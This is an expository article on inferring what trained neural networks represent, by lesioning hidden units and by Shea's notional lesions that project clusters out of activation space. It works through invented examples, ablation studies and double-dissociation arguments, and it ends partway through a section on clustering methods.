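# Lesioning hidden units and removing clusters by projection to infer what a trained network represents

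## Hidden units, activation space and clusters

An artificial neural network consists of many simple processing units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network mostly gives the right answers, but it does not show what the parts inside have come to represent. One way to find out is to remove a part and see which inputs the network then gets wrong. Neurologists similarly infer what a brain region does from what a patient can no longer do after it is damaged. Such damage is called a lesion, and people who study networks have borrowed the word.

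An experimenter can remove either a single unit or a pattern of activity spread over many units. To remove a pattern, the experimenter subtracts the component in that pattern's direction from every state of the layer. Shea (2003) proposed this operation in his doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, and called it a "notional lesion".

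### A network with two hidden units

The simplest networks to which these methods apply are feedforward classifiers, in which signals run one way, from input to output. The input units hold numbers that encode the thing to classify and send them to the hidden units, which lie between the input and output units. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result is the unit's activation level. The output units do the same with the hidden units' activation levels, and the most active output unit gives the network's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares input units to sensory neurons, output units to motor neurons and hidden units to all other neurons.

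An input's activation vector is the list of activation levels it produces across a layer. A layer with two units gives a vector of two numbers, which is a point on a plane with one axis per unit. This plane is the layer's activation space. A layer with eighty units has an eighty-dimensional space, which can't be drawn, but distances between points are measured the same way.

Take an invented network with two hidden units, and one output unit that weights them by 2 and 1. Four inputs might give these values:

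| Input | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Weighted sum at the output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A and B lie 0.14 apart in activation space, while A and C lie 0.86 apart. The four points form two clusters, which are groups of activation vectors that lie close together relative to the spread of all the vectors in the layer. Each cluster has a centroid, the average of its vectors, which is (0.85, 0.65) for A and B and (0.15, 0.25) for C and D.

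### Units or clusters as the vehicles of content

If a hidden layer represents anything about the input, some physical state or pattern in the layer must represent it. Philosophers call that state or pattern the vehicle of content, and what it represents the content. A researcher can identify the content correctly but still be wrong about the vehicle. For example, a network may represent vowels even though no single unit represents them.

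A classifier's designers assign each output unit to one class. What Shea calls the microfeatural assumption extends this interpretation to the hidden layer. On this assumption, single hidden units are the basic representational vehicles. Each stands for some property of the input, and a pattern across the layer stands for a combination of those properties, in proportion to the units' activation levels. To find a unit's property, investigators collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. The assumption holds by design for some networks. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes one by McClelland and Rumelhart in which most units represent the presence of a feature, and sets of features define the higher-order concepts. In a trained hidden layer, nobody assigns features to the units, and the units may not correspond to any.

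Shea objects to the assumption for several reasons. The inputs that activate a hidden unit often have little in common, so the property it supposedly stands for becomes a long disjunction. Adding one unit to the layer changes the content of every pattern in it. Two networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights rarely end up with matching units, so describing them unit by unit cannot show what their success has in common. It is also unclear how such a description would explain correct answers to inputs outside the training set. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), Churchland and Sejnowski had already argued about brains, on more general grounds, that explanations of cognition would refer to networks and systems rather than directly to single neurons.

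Shea proposes instead that the clusters are the vehicles, and he offers a bold and a modest reading of this. On the bold reading, every point in a cluster counts as the same vehicle, just as every voltage in a certain range counts as a 0 in a digital computer. On the modest reading, each cluster has a vector at its centre, and any other activation vector can be described as a combination of these.

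### The case for clusters

Part of the argument is that the next layer takes the activation vector as its input, so two nearby vectors give it similar inputs. If *w* is the list of weights into an output unit and *x* and *y* are two activation vectors, the unit's weighted sums differ by *w* · (*x* − *y*). The size of this difference is at most the length of *w* times the distance between *x* and *y*. In the invented network, that limit is about 0.32 for A and B, and the actual difference is 0.1.

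Points that produce similar results need not be close together. The vector (1.0, 0.3) is 0.45 away from A but produces the same sum, 2.3. Shea accepts that the weights can bring distant points together, and says they must do so at some stage for the network to do its job. He claims that only proximity guarantees similar treatment whatever the weights are. That seems right, though very large weights can still push nearby points apart, and Shea himself suggests that one might measure distance by the difference it makes at the next layer.

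Training can produce clusters because the network must group inputs of the same class by the output layer, even if they start out scattered. A hidden layer can do part of this grouping by moving some of those inputs closer together.

Trained networks often correctly classify new inputs whose numerical encoding matches nothing in the training set. Shea cites several modelling studies in which the activation vectors of such inputs fell into clusters that the training inputs had already formed. When this happens, the network processes the new inputs just as it processed some of the old ones. The same processing could give right answers for the new inputs by luck, but Shea thinks the better explanation is that they share a property with the old inputs in the cluster, that this property matters to the task, and that the network uses the cluster to track it. He leaves the question of how many networks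 fit this description to experiment.

Another advantage of clusters is that different networks can share them. Shea relies here on an experiment by Laakso and Cottrell (2000), who trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours, using four input encodings and between one and ten hidden units. For each network, they ranked all pairs of samples by their distance in the hidden layer's activation space, then compared the rankings. Networks with three or more hidden units arranged the colours in much the same way, whatever the encoding. This is good evidence that networks share some structure above the level of individual units. It is weaker evidence that they share clusters, because, as Shea notes, two networks could match on this test without forming any. Townsend (2023), who extended the test to new colour networks, concluded that the arrangement of all the points relative to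 one another explains more than the clusters do.

### What a cluster represents

To find what a cluster represents under Shea's rule, one presents the inputs to the trained network again with its weights fixed, records the hidden layer's activation vectors, keeps those for correctly classified inputs, and groups them by distance. A cluster then represents that the current input has the property that the inputs in the cluster share, that distinguishes them from those in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to what the output units represent.

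Each part of the rule excludes some properties. Suppose every input in one cluster is red and every input in another is blue. "Coloured" is common to the first cluster but not distinctive of it. "Red or blue or green or yellow" is also true of everything in the first cluster, but Shea rules it out because such a gerrymandered disjunction does not enter into causal laws. He admits that saying which properties are natural enough to qualify is a problem for metaphysics, and he adopts an existing answer instead of giving his own. The rule also allows for error. If a new input lands in the red cluster but is not red, the hidden layer has misrepresented it, and the network will usually give a wrong answer.

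The content is derived from the meaning of the output units, which the builder of a supervised network chooses. Shea accepts this. He aims to use the agreed meanings of the outputs to work out what the hidden layer represents, since nobody has assigned it a meaning.

Shea's main example is NETtalk, the network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. They examined its hidden layer by pairing each input with its nearest neighbour in activation space, then each pair with the nearest pair, and so on, until they had a tree. At the broadest level the tree divided vowels from consonants, with finer phonetic types further down. The network's task was to identify individual phonemes, the separate sounds of the language, so dividing vowels from consonants was a coarser, intermediate step. By Shea's rule, one cluster represents that the input is a vowel,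 because its members share that property, the inputs in the consonant cluster lack it, and being a vowel bears on which phoneme is correct.

Other networks give similar results. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a body of text, and its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the input codes contained no grammatical information. A critic could reply that analysts find familiar categories because those are the ones they look for, and Shea concedes that only wider testing would resolve this.

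### Why remove anything

The analysis so far shows which inputs produce which activation vectors, but not whether the network uses the clusters. Suppose the output unit in the invented network had weights of 0.4 and −0.7 instead of 2 and 1. The hidden layer would still form the same two clusters, because the output weights play no part in producing them. But both centroids would now give a weighted sum of −0.115, so the unit's output would not distinguish the two clusters. A layer with many units could contain both structure that affects the output and structure that doesn't, and a cluster analysis would show both.

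The same difficulty arises for single units. With output weights of 2 and 0, the second hidden unit still responds more to A and B than to C and D, but it has no effect on the output. Shea makes a related point about untrained networks, where the weights are random yet every hidden unit responds to some inputs more than to others. An investigator who relies on preferred inputs could therefore assign each unit a content. Shea treats this as a reduction to absurdity of the microfeatural assumption, but it is an equally strong objection to any inference from preferred inputs alone. His own rule only partly avoids the objection, because it requires that the *property* be relevant to the task, and a cluster can meet that requirement even if it makes no difference to the answer.

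Shea discusses the work of Lettvin and colleagues, who in 1959 recorded from ganglion cells in the frog's retina and found that small, dark, moving shapes made the cells fire more. The conclusion that the cells represent bugs also rested on the finding that this firing triggered the frog's attempts to catch and eat prey. In an artificial network, researchers can get more direct evidence of how a unit or cluster affects the output by removing it, running the inputs again and examining the errors.

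In section 7.5 of his thesis, Shea describes deleting a hidden unit, called a unit lesion, as a standard way to investigate a network. He thinks this method rests on the microfeatural assumption and has been useful only because clusters sometimes roughly line up with units. If clusters are the vehicles, one should remove a cluster instead. He proposes transforming the weights so that any component of an activation pattern in the cluster's direction is subtracted, and thanks Jon Barton in a footnote for the suggestion. This proposal fits the modest reading of his theory better than the bold one, since it treats an activation vector as a mixture from which one component can be removed.

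Shea does not report a test of the notional lesion in this section. He describes the errors that should follow if the theory is right, and presents the notional lesion as a way to make such predictions about what a cluster contributes. Deleting a unit was supposed to resemble something that can happen to a brain, but Shea acknowledges that subtracting a direction from every pattern in a layer has "no obvious neural correlate". This matters if the network is meant to model brain damage, but much less if the question is what the network itself represents.

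Shea returned to the cluster theory in an article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), which again proposes a way to identify vehicles and uses it to defend the idea that connectionist networks represent. Townsend's summary of the article covers the requirements on a vehicle, the clusters and their content, but doesn't mention a lesion. The thesis is the better source for the notional lesion.

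## Deleting one hidden unit and reading the errors

To carry out unit lesions, the experimenter keeps the trained network's weights fixed and works through a hidden layer one unit at a time:

1. Run a set of labelled inputs through the intact network and record its accuracy on each class.
2. Pick one hidden unit and fix its activation at a constant value, usually zero, whatever the input.
3. Run the same inputs again.
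4. Count the errors in each class, leaving out those the intact network already made.
5. Infer the unit's role from the classes that suffered and the classes that didn't.
6. Restore the unit and go on to the next one.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single hidden units from a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. Removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each, on 6 and 8 by around 30, and on the remaining four by less than 10. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1. Removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4 points.

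The errors suggest that unit 19 carries something specific to 1s and that unit 12 carries something 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s have in common. They don't show what that common property is. It could be a long vertical stroke, but testing this would take images that differ in that stroke and in little else.

Class labels can also be too coarse to show what a unit does. Removing unit 20 caused errors on some 1s, 6s and 9s. Meyes and colleagues plotted the test images on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together, and within each digit most of the newly misclassified images lay near one another. The unit apparently mattered for certain ways of writing these digits. A table with one row per digit would have shown only a partial loss of accuracy on three digits.

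Some lesions improve accuracy on a particular digit. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points. The suggested explanation is that training traded accuracy on a few digits for accuracy on many more. Such an improvement is also evidence about what the unit does, since it must have been pushing some 5s towards a wrong answer.

Baseline accuracy has to be measured separately for each class because intact networks classify some classes better than others. This network's accuracy ranged from 91.4% on 8s to 98.4% on 1s. The weights have to stay fixed because networks recover quickly with further training. In VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters (sets of weights applied at every position in the image) from each of the two most important layers in turn, then resumed training. One pass through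 the training data brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. If an experimenter allowed even that much training before the test, it would measure what the network can relearn.

### What to put in the unit's place

Fixing a unit at zero sounds like the obvious way to remove it, but it does two things at once. Take the invented network from the previous section, whose output unit weights its two hidden units by 2 and 1, and suppose that the output unit answers "yes" when its weighted sum exceeds 1.5. The intact network then answers "yes" to A and B and "no" to C and D. The mean activation of hidden unit 1 over the four inputs is 0.5, so the two ways of removing it give these sums:

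| Input | Intact | Unit 1 fixed at zero | Unit 1 fixed at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The network gets A and B wrong when unit 1 is set to zero, but makes no errors when unit 1 is set to its mean. Both lesions destroy all the information the unit carried, because its activation no longer depends on the input. The zero lesion also lowers the average sum by 1.0, which pushes A and B below the threshold. Hidden unit 2 still separates A and B from C and D. An investigator who tried only the zero lesion would wrongly conclude that the network needs unit 1 to tell the two pairs apart.

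Fixing a unit at its mean can still do more damage than fixing it at zero. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods by removing more and more units from networks trained to classify small colour photographs. Fixing the units at their means did significantly more damage. They warn that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes can itself do harm, and this may be what happened. Their units used an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative sum, so zero was a normal output. The mean of such a unit can be a value it hardly ever outputs.

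Other methods cut the unit's connections. Cutting the outgoing connections has the same effect on the next layer as fixing the unit's activation at zero. Cutting the incoming connections has that effect only if the unit outputs zero when it receives no input. Meyes and colleagues set the incoming weights to zero in their digit network, which worked because it used ReLU units without a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum). A sigmoid unit, whose activation function is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, would keep sending 0.5 to the next layer if it had no bias and its inputs were cut.

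An experimenter can also add random noise to a unit's activation, which blurs its signal without necessarily changing its average. The result varies from run to run, so the test needs repeating. Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, listed deletion, strengthening, weakening, resetting and noise as possible lesions, and distinguished damage to one area from damage spread thinly across the network. Small objected that modellers were adding noise to connections everywhere to imitate strokes, which destroy one area of the brain. An experimenter who only wants to know what a network represents may also prefer damage in one place, because it is then clear which unit to credit with the lost ability.

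How much the kind of damage matters depends on the network. Several early studies found that it made little difference, and most modellers came to assume this was true. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) tested the assumption on two models. It compared cutting a random share of connections, removing a random share of units, adding noise to the weights, adding noise to the activations, and multiplying all weights by a constant below 1.

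Guest and colleagues trained one of the models, which names objects from their visual features, on two sets of 48 object descriptions, with 20 networks for each set. They applied every kind of damage except activation noise. With the first set, cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts about equally, while noise in the weights impaired animals more. With the second, cutting connections impaired artefacts more, and noise still impaired animals more. Removing units produced a small disadvantage for animals with the first set and for artefacts with the second, but the second result was not reliable when they generated further versions of that training set. They traced much of the difference between the sets to the number of features each animal had, which was about 42 in the first set and about 36 in the second. Adding features to the animals in the second set reproduced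 the results of the first.

The other model makes simulated tea and coffee, one action at a time. Four of the five kinds of damage to it led to the same errors. Mildly damaged networks tended to go wrong between subtasks, such as after adding the sugar and before adding the cream. They left out subtasks when making coffee and inserted unwanted ones when making tea. The fifth kind, scaling down the weights, had no effect up to a certain point and then caused omissions.

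These experiments damaged random portions of a network rather than one chosen unit, and they did not test replacement by the mean, so they are only indirect evidence about unit lesions. Still, they give a good reason to repeat a unit lesion with a second kind of damage. If the errors change when the unit's output is set to its mean instead of zero, as they do in the invented network, the errors depend partly on the replacement value and are poor evidence of what the unit contributed.

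### Measuring how much a unit matters

A table of errors describes one lesion in detail, but ranking the units of a layer takes a single number for each. Mozer and Smolensky proposed one in *Skeletonization* (1989), a paper about trimming unneeded units from networks. The relevance of unit *i* is

relevance(*i*) = *E*(without unit *i*) − *E*(with unit *i*),

where *E* is the network's total error over a set of inputs. A positive relevance means that the network does worse without the unit, and a relevance near zero marks the unit as a candidate for removal. In the invented network, taking *E* as the number of wrong answers and removing units by fixing them at zero, hidden unit 1 has a relevance of 2. Hidden unit 2 has a relevance of 0, because A and B still reach 1.6 and 1.8 without it.

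Computing relevance exactly requires running all the inputs again for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output by an imaginary gate α, where α = 1 leaves the unit intact and α = 0 removes it. They estimated relevance from how fast the error rises as the gate begins to close, which is −∂*E*/∂α at α = 1. The standard training algorithm can calculate this for all units together.

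The estimate uses the effect of slightly weakening the unit to predict the effect of removing it, and this prediction can be badly wrong. If the gate on hidden unit 1 closes gradually, A and B both stay above the threshold until α falls to 0.5, and then both become errors. The slope at α = 1 is therefore zero, although the true relevance is 2. Counting errors exaggerates the problem because the count changes in jumps. Mozer and Smolensky used a smoother measure, but its slope still describes only the first small step.

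Relevance also averages over inputs, so unit 3 of the digit network would get a high score that hides the improvement on 5s. One remedy is to compute relevance for each class separately. Another is to add a measure of how unevenly the damage is spread across classes. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) does this by taking the largest change in accuracy on any one class, subtracting the average change on the others, and dividing by the sum of the two. If a lesion lowers accuracy by 60 points on one class and by an average of 5 on the others, the index is 55/65, or about 0.85. It is also about 0.85 if the losses are 6 points and half a point, so the index has to be read together with the size of the effect.

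### Checking lesions against a separate analysis of each unit

All of these measures describe what happens when a unit is missing. To check whether they lead to the right conclusion about what the unit does, we need an independent way to find that out. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) set out to provide one in *Functional localization and double dissociations*. They lesioned every hidden unit of their networks by fixing it at zero. Separately, they recorded each unit's activation in the intact network for every input, grouped the inputs that activated the unit to a similar degree, and looked for features that the inputs in a group shared.

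They used two kinds of hidden unit. A sigmoid unit becomes more active as its weighted sum rises. The other kind, which they call a value unit, has a bell-shaped activation function, so it responds strongly when the sum is close to a particular value and weakly when the sum is higher or lower.

Medler and colleagues took one of their tasks from earlier work by Bullinaria and Chater. The network must copy eight input bits to its output, but flip the last three whenever the first four are 0000 or 1111. This exception covers 32 of the 256 patterns. The task imitates English spelling, where most words follow a general rule of pronunciation and some groups follow a rule of their own. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks on the task, each with 16 hidden units. For each lesion, they compared the percentage of errors on patterns that follow the general rule with the percentage on the exceptions.

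On average, 2.55 of a network's 16 lesions caused no errors, 4.75 impaired the exceptions and the general rule about equally, 4.75 impaired the exceptions more, and 3.90 impaired the general rule more. The networks therefore contained double dissociations, which are pairs of lesions where one impairs task A but spares task B and the other does the reverse. Many of these dissociations were partial, since any difference of more than 10 percentage points counted.

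For one network, they report that ten of the 16 hidden units each encoded a single bit of the input, and that lesioning these units impaired the general rule. Three others, H7, H8 and H12, encoded the patterns that fall under the exception. Removing any of them impaired performance on the exceptions more than on the patterns that follow the rule, by 31 to 50 percentage points. The remaining three had no structure that the analysis could interpret, and removing them had little effect. The result for H10 looks odd because it is one of the ten single-bit units, yet the difference between the two groups after its removal was zero. The published difference doesn't show whether the lesion caused no errors or impaired both groups equally.

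To quantify the agreement, Medler and colleagues measured how much each unit's activation varied across the inputs. A unit that is strongly active for some inputs and inactive for the rest has a high variance, which they took as a sign that the unit had specialised. Variance was closely correlated with the number of lesion errors, accounting for 78% of the variation in errors (R² = 0.78).

The relationship is strong, but part of it follows from the method, because a unit that is almost always near zero has low variance, and fixing it at zero changes almost nothing. The network may also have been unusual. Nine of its lesions impaired the general rule by at least 10 points more than the exceptions, compared with an average of 3.90 such lesions across the 20 networks. Variance also measures how sharply a unit responds rather than what it responds to, so even a perfect correlation would not show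 whether the errors identify the unit's role.

The other task speaks to that more directly. The network had to classify short logical arguments built on the connectives "If … then", "Or" and "Not both … and". There were two forms of "If … then" argument, modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P). The network had nine hidden units. These are the errors that each lesion caused in the version with value units:

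| Unit removed | "Or" | "Not both … and" | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 72 | 192 |
| H2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 144 |
| H3 | 66 | 59 | 9 | 58 | 192 |
| H4 | 67 | 0 | 48 | 21 | 136 |
| H5 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 192 |
| H6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| H7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 36 |

Deleting H5 makes the network fail only on "If … then" arguments, and deleting H6 makes it fail only on "Not both … and" arguments. Given this double dissociation, anyone reading the table would assign one connective to each unit.

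The separate analysis agreed with the lesion result for H6 but not for H5, which responded to "Not both … and" as well as "If … then". Lesioning H5 had revealed only its response to "If … then". Medler and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the table allows a guess. H6 also responds to "Not both … and", so the network may not need H5 for those arguments when H6 is intact, although H5 is not enough to get them right when H6 is removed. Alternatively, H5's response to "Not both … and" may never have affected the output, in which case the lesion correctly showed what H5 contributes to the output but not everything it responds to. Lesion errors alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

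The version with sigmoid units was harder to interpret because an average lesion caused 194 errors instead of 121 and spread them over more types of error. Removing H2 did not affect "Not both … and", and removing H8 did not affect "Or", but both lesions also damaged "If … then". Here the separate analysis matched the lesions, because H2 responded to "If … then" and "Or", and H8 to "If … then" and "Not both … and". However, the relationship between variance and total errors nearly disappeared, with an R² of 0.13 (not statistically significant) compared with 0.81 for the value units. Sigmoid units were the standard kind at the time, so the close agreement in the value-unit networks may not extend to most of the networks people were lesioning.

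### Units that cover for each other

The case of H5 may be an example of redundancy, the most common reason a lesion fails to reveal a unit's role. In the invented network, fixing hidden unit 1 at its mean causes no errors, and neither does fixing hidden unit 2 at its mean of 0.45, so each unit seems useless when tested alone. Fixing both at once gives every input a sum of 1.45, which is below the threshold, and the network gets A and B wrong. Each unit carries enough information to separate the pairs, so lesioning only one of them doesn't reveal its role.

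Meyes and colleagues looked for this in their digit network by removing units in pairs and comparing the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. Removing a pair often did more damage than the sum. With one pair, the network classified more than half of the images of one digit correctly after either lesion alone but incorrectly after both. The pattern also held for improvements. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on 5s by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when they were removed separately.

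Lesioning pairs helps, but the number of tests grows quickly with layer size. A layer of 20 units has 190 pairs, and a layer of 300 has 44,850. Three or more units can share a role, and later layers can partly make up for a lost unit, so testing every pair and finding no effect still wouldn't prove that a unit has no role.

Contribution analysis predicts how many inputs depend on single units without lesioning each one. Sanger introduced the method in 1989, and Bullinaria describes this use of it in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*. A hidden unit's contribution to an output unit is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. This is divided by the output unit's total input, including the threshold. If the ratio is above 1, removing the hidden unit reverses the sign of the total and changes the answer. For input A in the invented network, the total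 is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8. Hidden unit 1 contributes 1.6, a ratio of 2, and hidden unit 2 contributes 0.7, a ratio just under 0.9. This agrees with the zero lesions, in which only removing hidden unit 1 caused an error on A.

Bullinaria reports how the ratios change with network size, using a simple model from his work with Chater. In the smallest networks that could learn the task, every input depended on at least one unit with a ratio above 1. The proportion of inputs that did so fell as the number of hidden units grew, and reached zero above about 150. In networks of that size, no single deletion changes any answer. His own model of reading aloud had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required, so that losing any one would have very little effect. Deleting those units one at a time would therefore produce very few errors to read.

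If a network has barely enough units, an empty table therefore suggests that the unit is idle. Nearly every table is empty in a large network, so an empty one gives almost no information about the unit.

### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds only to pictures of cats may not be the one the network needs for recognising cats, because units in the untrained networks that Shea discusses also have preferences. So if single lesions are often uninformative, going back to asking which inputs a unit prefers may not help. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selectivity indicates importance in trained networks by comparing each unit's selectivity with the damage its removal caused.

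They defined the selectivity of a unit as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to one class only.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship. Many highly selective units could be deleted with almost no damage. In a network for small colour photographs the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective units also showed no sign of mattering more in a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, a large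 collection of labelled photographs.

The selectivity index may undervalue some useful units. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 for five of ten classes and 0.1 for the other five. It separates the two groups perfectly, which should help any classifier, but its selectivity is only 0.33. Morcos and colleagues anticipated this objection and got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, whichever classes it distinguishes.

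Redundancy is a more serious objection. A network with several units selective for cats can lose any one of them and still recognise cats, even if it could not do so without all of them. The finding would then be about the importance of single selective units, not of selectivity itself. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for classes, and they point out that units selective for features, such as a texture or a shape, might behave differently.

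Meyes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by mapping the units of an image classifier trained on pictures of clothing. The units most active for a class, those most selective for it, and those whose removal most harmed its classification formed different groups. They concluded that none of these measures, including the lesion, was enough on its own to establish a unit's importance. A lesion can have a large effect because the unit itself matters or because it lies on an important path through the network, and a single lesion doesn't distinguish the two.

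A unit's preferences and the effects of its lesion can both be accurate and still suggest different roles for the unit, as they do for H5. The lesion shows only what the rest of the network cannot do without the unit.

### What a double dissociation establishes

Neuropsychologists have long treated double dissociations as their best evidence about how the mind is organised. Broca's patients understood speech fairly well but could not produce it, while Wernicke's spoke but understood little. A single dissociation might mean only that one task is harder and fails first under any damage. Two opposite dissociations rule this out, which suggests but does not prove that the tasks rely on separate components.

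Plaut's *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* explains that this conclusion assumes the system consists of discrete components, each with its own function, joined by pathways. It also assumes that damage can affect one component while leaving the rest intact. A hidden layer in which every unit connects to every output has no such components built in.

Farah built several models in 1994 whose parts all interacted, and lesions to them still produced double dissociations. Medler and colleagues accept the result but point out that her models, like most others of the time, had some specialisation built into their wiring. In Medler and colleagues' own networks, any specialisation came from training. They conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialised units but not separate modules. In the sigmoid logic network, for example, separate lesions to H2 and H8 dissociate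 "Or" from "Not both … and", yet the network relies on both units for "If … then".

The object-naming model raises some doubt about whether even specialised units are required. With one of its training sets, cutting connections impaired artefacts more than animals, while adding noise to the weights impaired animals more than artefacts. Guest and colleagues applied both kinds of damage across the whole network, so a difference in location can't explain the opposite impairments. The effects were small and both categories were impaired, so the result is much weaker than the classical pattern. It does show that two lesions can have different effects for reasons other than their location.

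Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995 that some double dissociations are artefacts of small networks. When a network has few units, each contributes a large share of the output, so removing one can cause errors on an arbitrary handful of inputs. Some lesions will then happen to impair regular items and others exceptions. In a large network, each unit contributes little and these accidents average out.

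Bullinaria damaged his 300-unit reading model by scaling or reducing the weights, adding noise to them, or removing random connections or hidden units. Each method first affected words with irregular pronunciations, such as "pint", as happens in surface dyslexia. None produced the opposite condition, phonological dyslexia, in which patients can read familiar words but not invented ones. For weight scaling, he traced the reason in activation space. The damage moves all the activation vectors in roughly the same direction, and the irregular words cross into the region for a wrong sound first because they started closest to its boundary.

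Medler and colleagues trained 16-unit networks on a similar kind of task, a rule with exceptions, and found that some lesions impaired the rule more while others impaired the exceptions more. Network size is a likely reason for the different results, although the two studies also differ in activation function and in how much they removed at a time. A double dissociation in a small network is more convincing if it also appears in a larger one trained on the same task.

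### Removing groups of units from language and vision models

Layers in current language models have thousands of units, and Bullinaria's figures suggest that deleting one at a time will usually achieve little. Recent studies remove groups instead. AlKhamissi and colleagues, in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), chose the groups with a test that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas. They presented sentences and strings of non-words to 18 language models and selected the units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the non-words. Removing these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, but removing randomly chosen units did not. With the same approach, they found specialised units for reasoning and for social understanding in only some of the models.

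In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025), Honarmand and colleagues applied the idea to models that handle both images and text. They identified units that respond selectively to written words and removed them. This impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension largely intact. Here too, removing random units did not have this effect.

These results seem to conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues, who found that selective units were no more important than others, but two differences between the experiments could explain this. The recent studies remove whole groups, including units that would have compensated for each other's loss. They also select units by a contrast between kinds of stimulus, whereas Morcos and colleagues used the classes that the network had to tell apart. The recent studies therefore come closer to measuring the feature selectivity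 that the earlier work left untested.

The comparison with random units shows that the harm doesn't depend only on how many units are removed. It is a fairly weak control, though, because units that respond strongly to sentences may be more active than average, and losing active units could be worse for any task. Removing equally active units without a preference for sentences would be a better test. The reading study partly addresses this concern, since the models kept their other abilities.

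When someone deletes a group of units, the resulting errors reflect the group as a whole, and some of its members may contribute nothing. Deleting a unit also removes its responses to everything else. For example, someone might delete H5 because it responds to "Not both … and", then find that the network can no longer handle "If … then".

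## Finding a cluster and the direction that stands for it

A notional lesion is aimed at one pattern of activity instead of at whole units, so the experimenter must first find the pattern and express it as a direction in activation space. Shea gives the core of a procedure. Filled out with the choices and checks it needs, it runs as follows:

1. Record the activation vectors of the inputs that the trained network classifies correctly.
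2. Choose a measure of distance and calculate the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Choose a clustering method and a number of clusters, and group the vectors.
4. Check that the same clusters appear with held-out inputs and in retrained networks.
5. Take the direction from some origin to the centroid of the chosen cluster.

Shea discards the misclassified inputs because he wants the clusters to explain how the network gets its answers right. If a badly written 7 falls among the 1s and the network classifies it as a 1, counting it as a member of that cluster would mean the cluster's inputs no longer all show the same digit. But misclassified inputs may well lie between clusters, in which case dropping them makes the clusters look better separated than they are. An experimenter should therefore report how many inputs this step removes and where their vectors lie.

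### Choosing a distance, a method and a number

Clustering usually uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. When Bullinaria clustered the average activation vectors for 65 letter-to-sound pairings in his 300-unit reading model, he got a similar result by summing the absolute differences on each unit instead. Measuring the angle between vectors can give a very different result. In the invented network, the two centroids, (0.85, 0.65) and (0.15, 0.25), are far apart compared with the spread within each cluster, but the angle between them, measured from the origin, is only 22°.

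Shea wants each member of a cluster to be relatively close to every other member. A hierarchical method called complete linkage uses a similar criterion. It measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members and merges the closest groups first. The merges form a tree, which the experimenter can cut lower for more clusters or higher for fewer. With k-means, another common method, the experimenter chooses the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm then moves that many centroids until each is the average of the vectors nearest to it.

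There may be no single correct number of clusters. Shea allows clusters to contain other clusters, so a layer might have one cluster for dogs and another for cats, both inside a larger one for mammals. The larger cluster has a different centroid from the smaller ones, and therefore a different direction. Choosing the level before running the lesion is safest, because otherwise a researcher could try several levels and pick the one whose errors look most meaningful.

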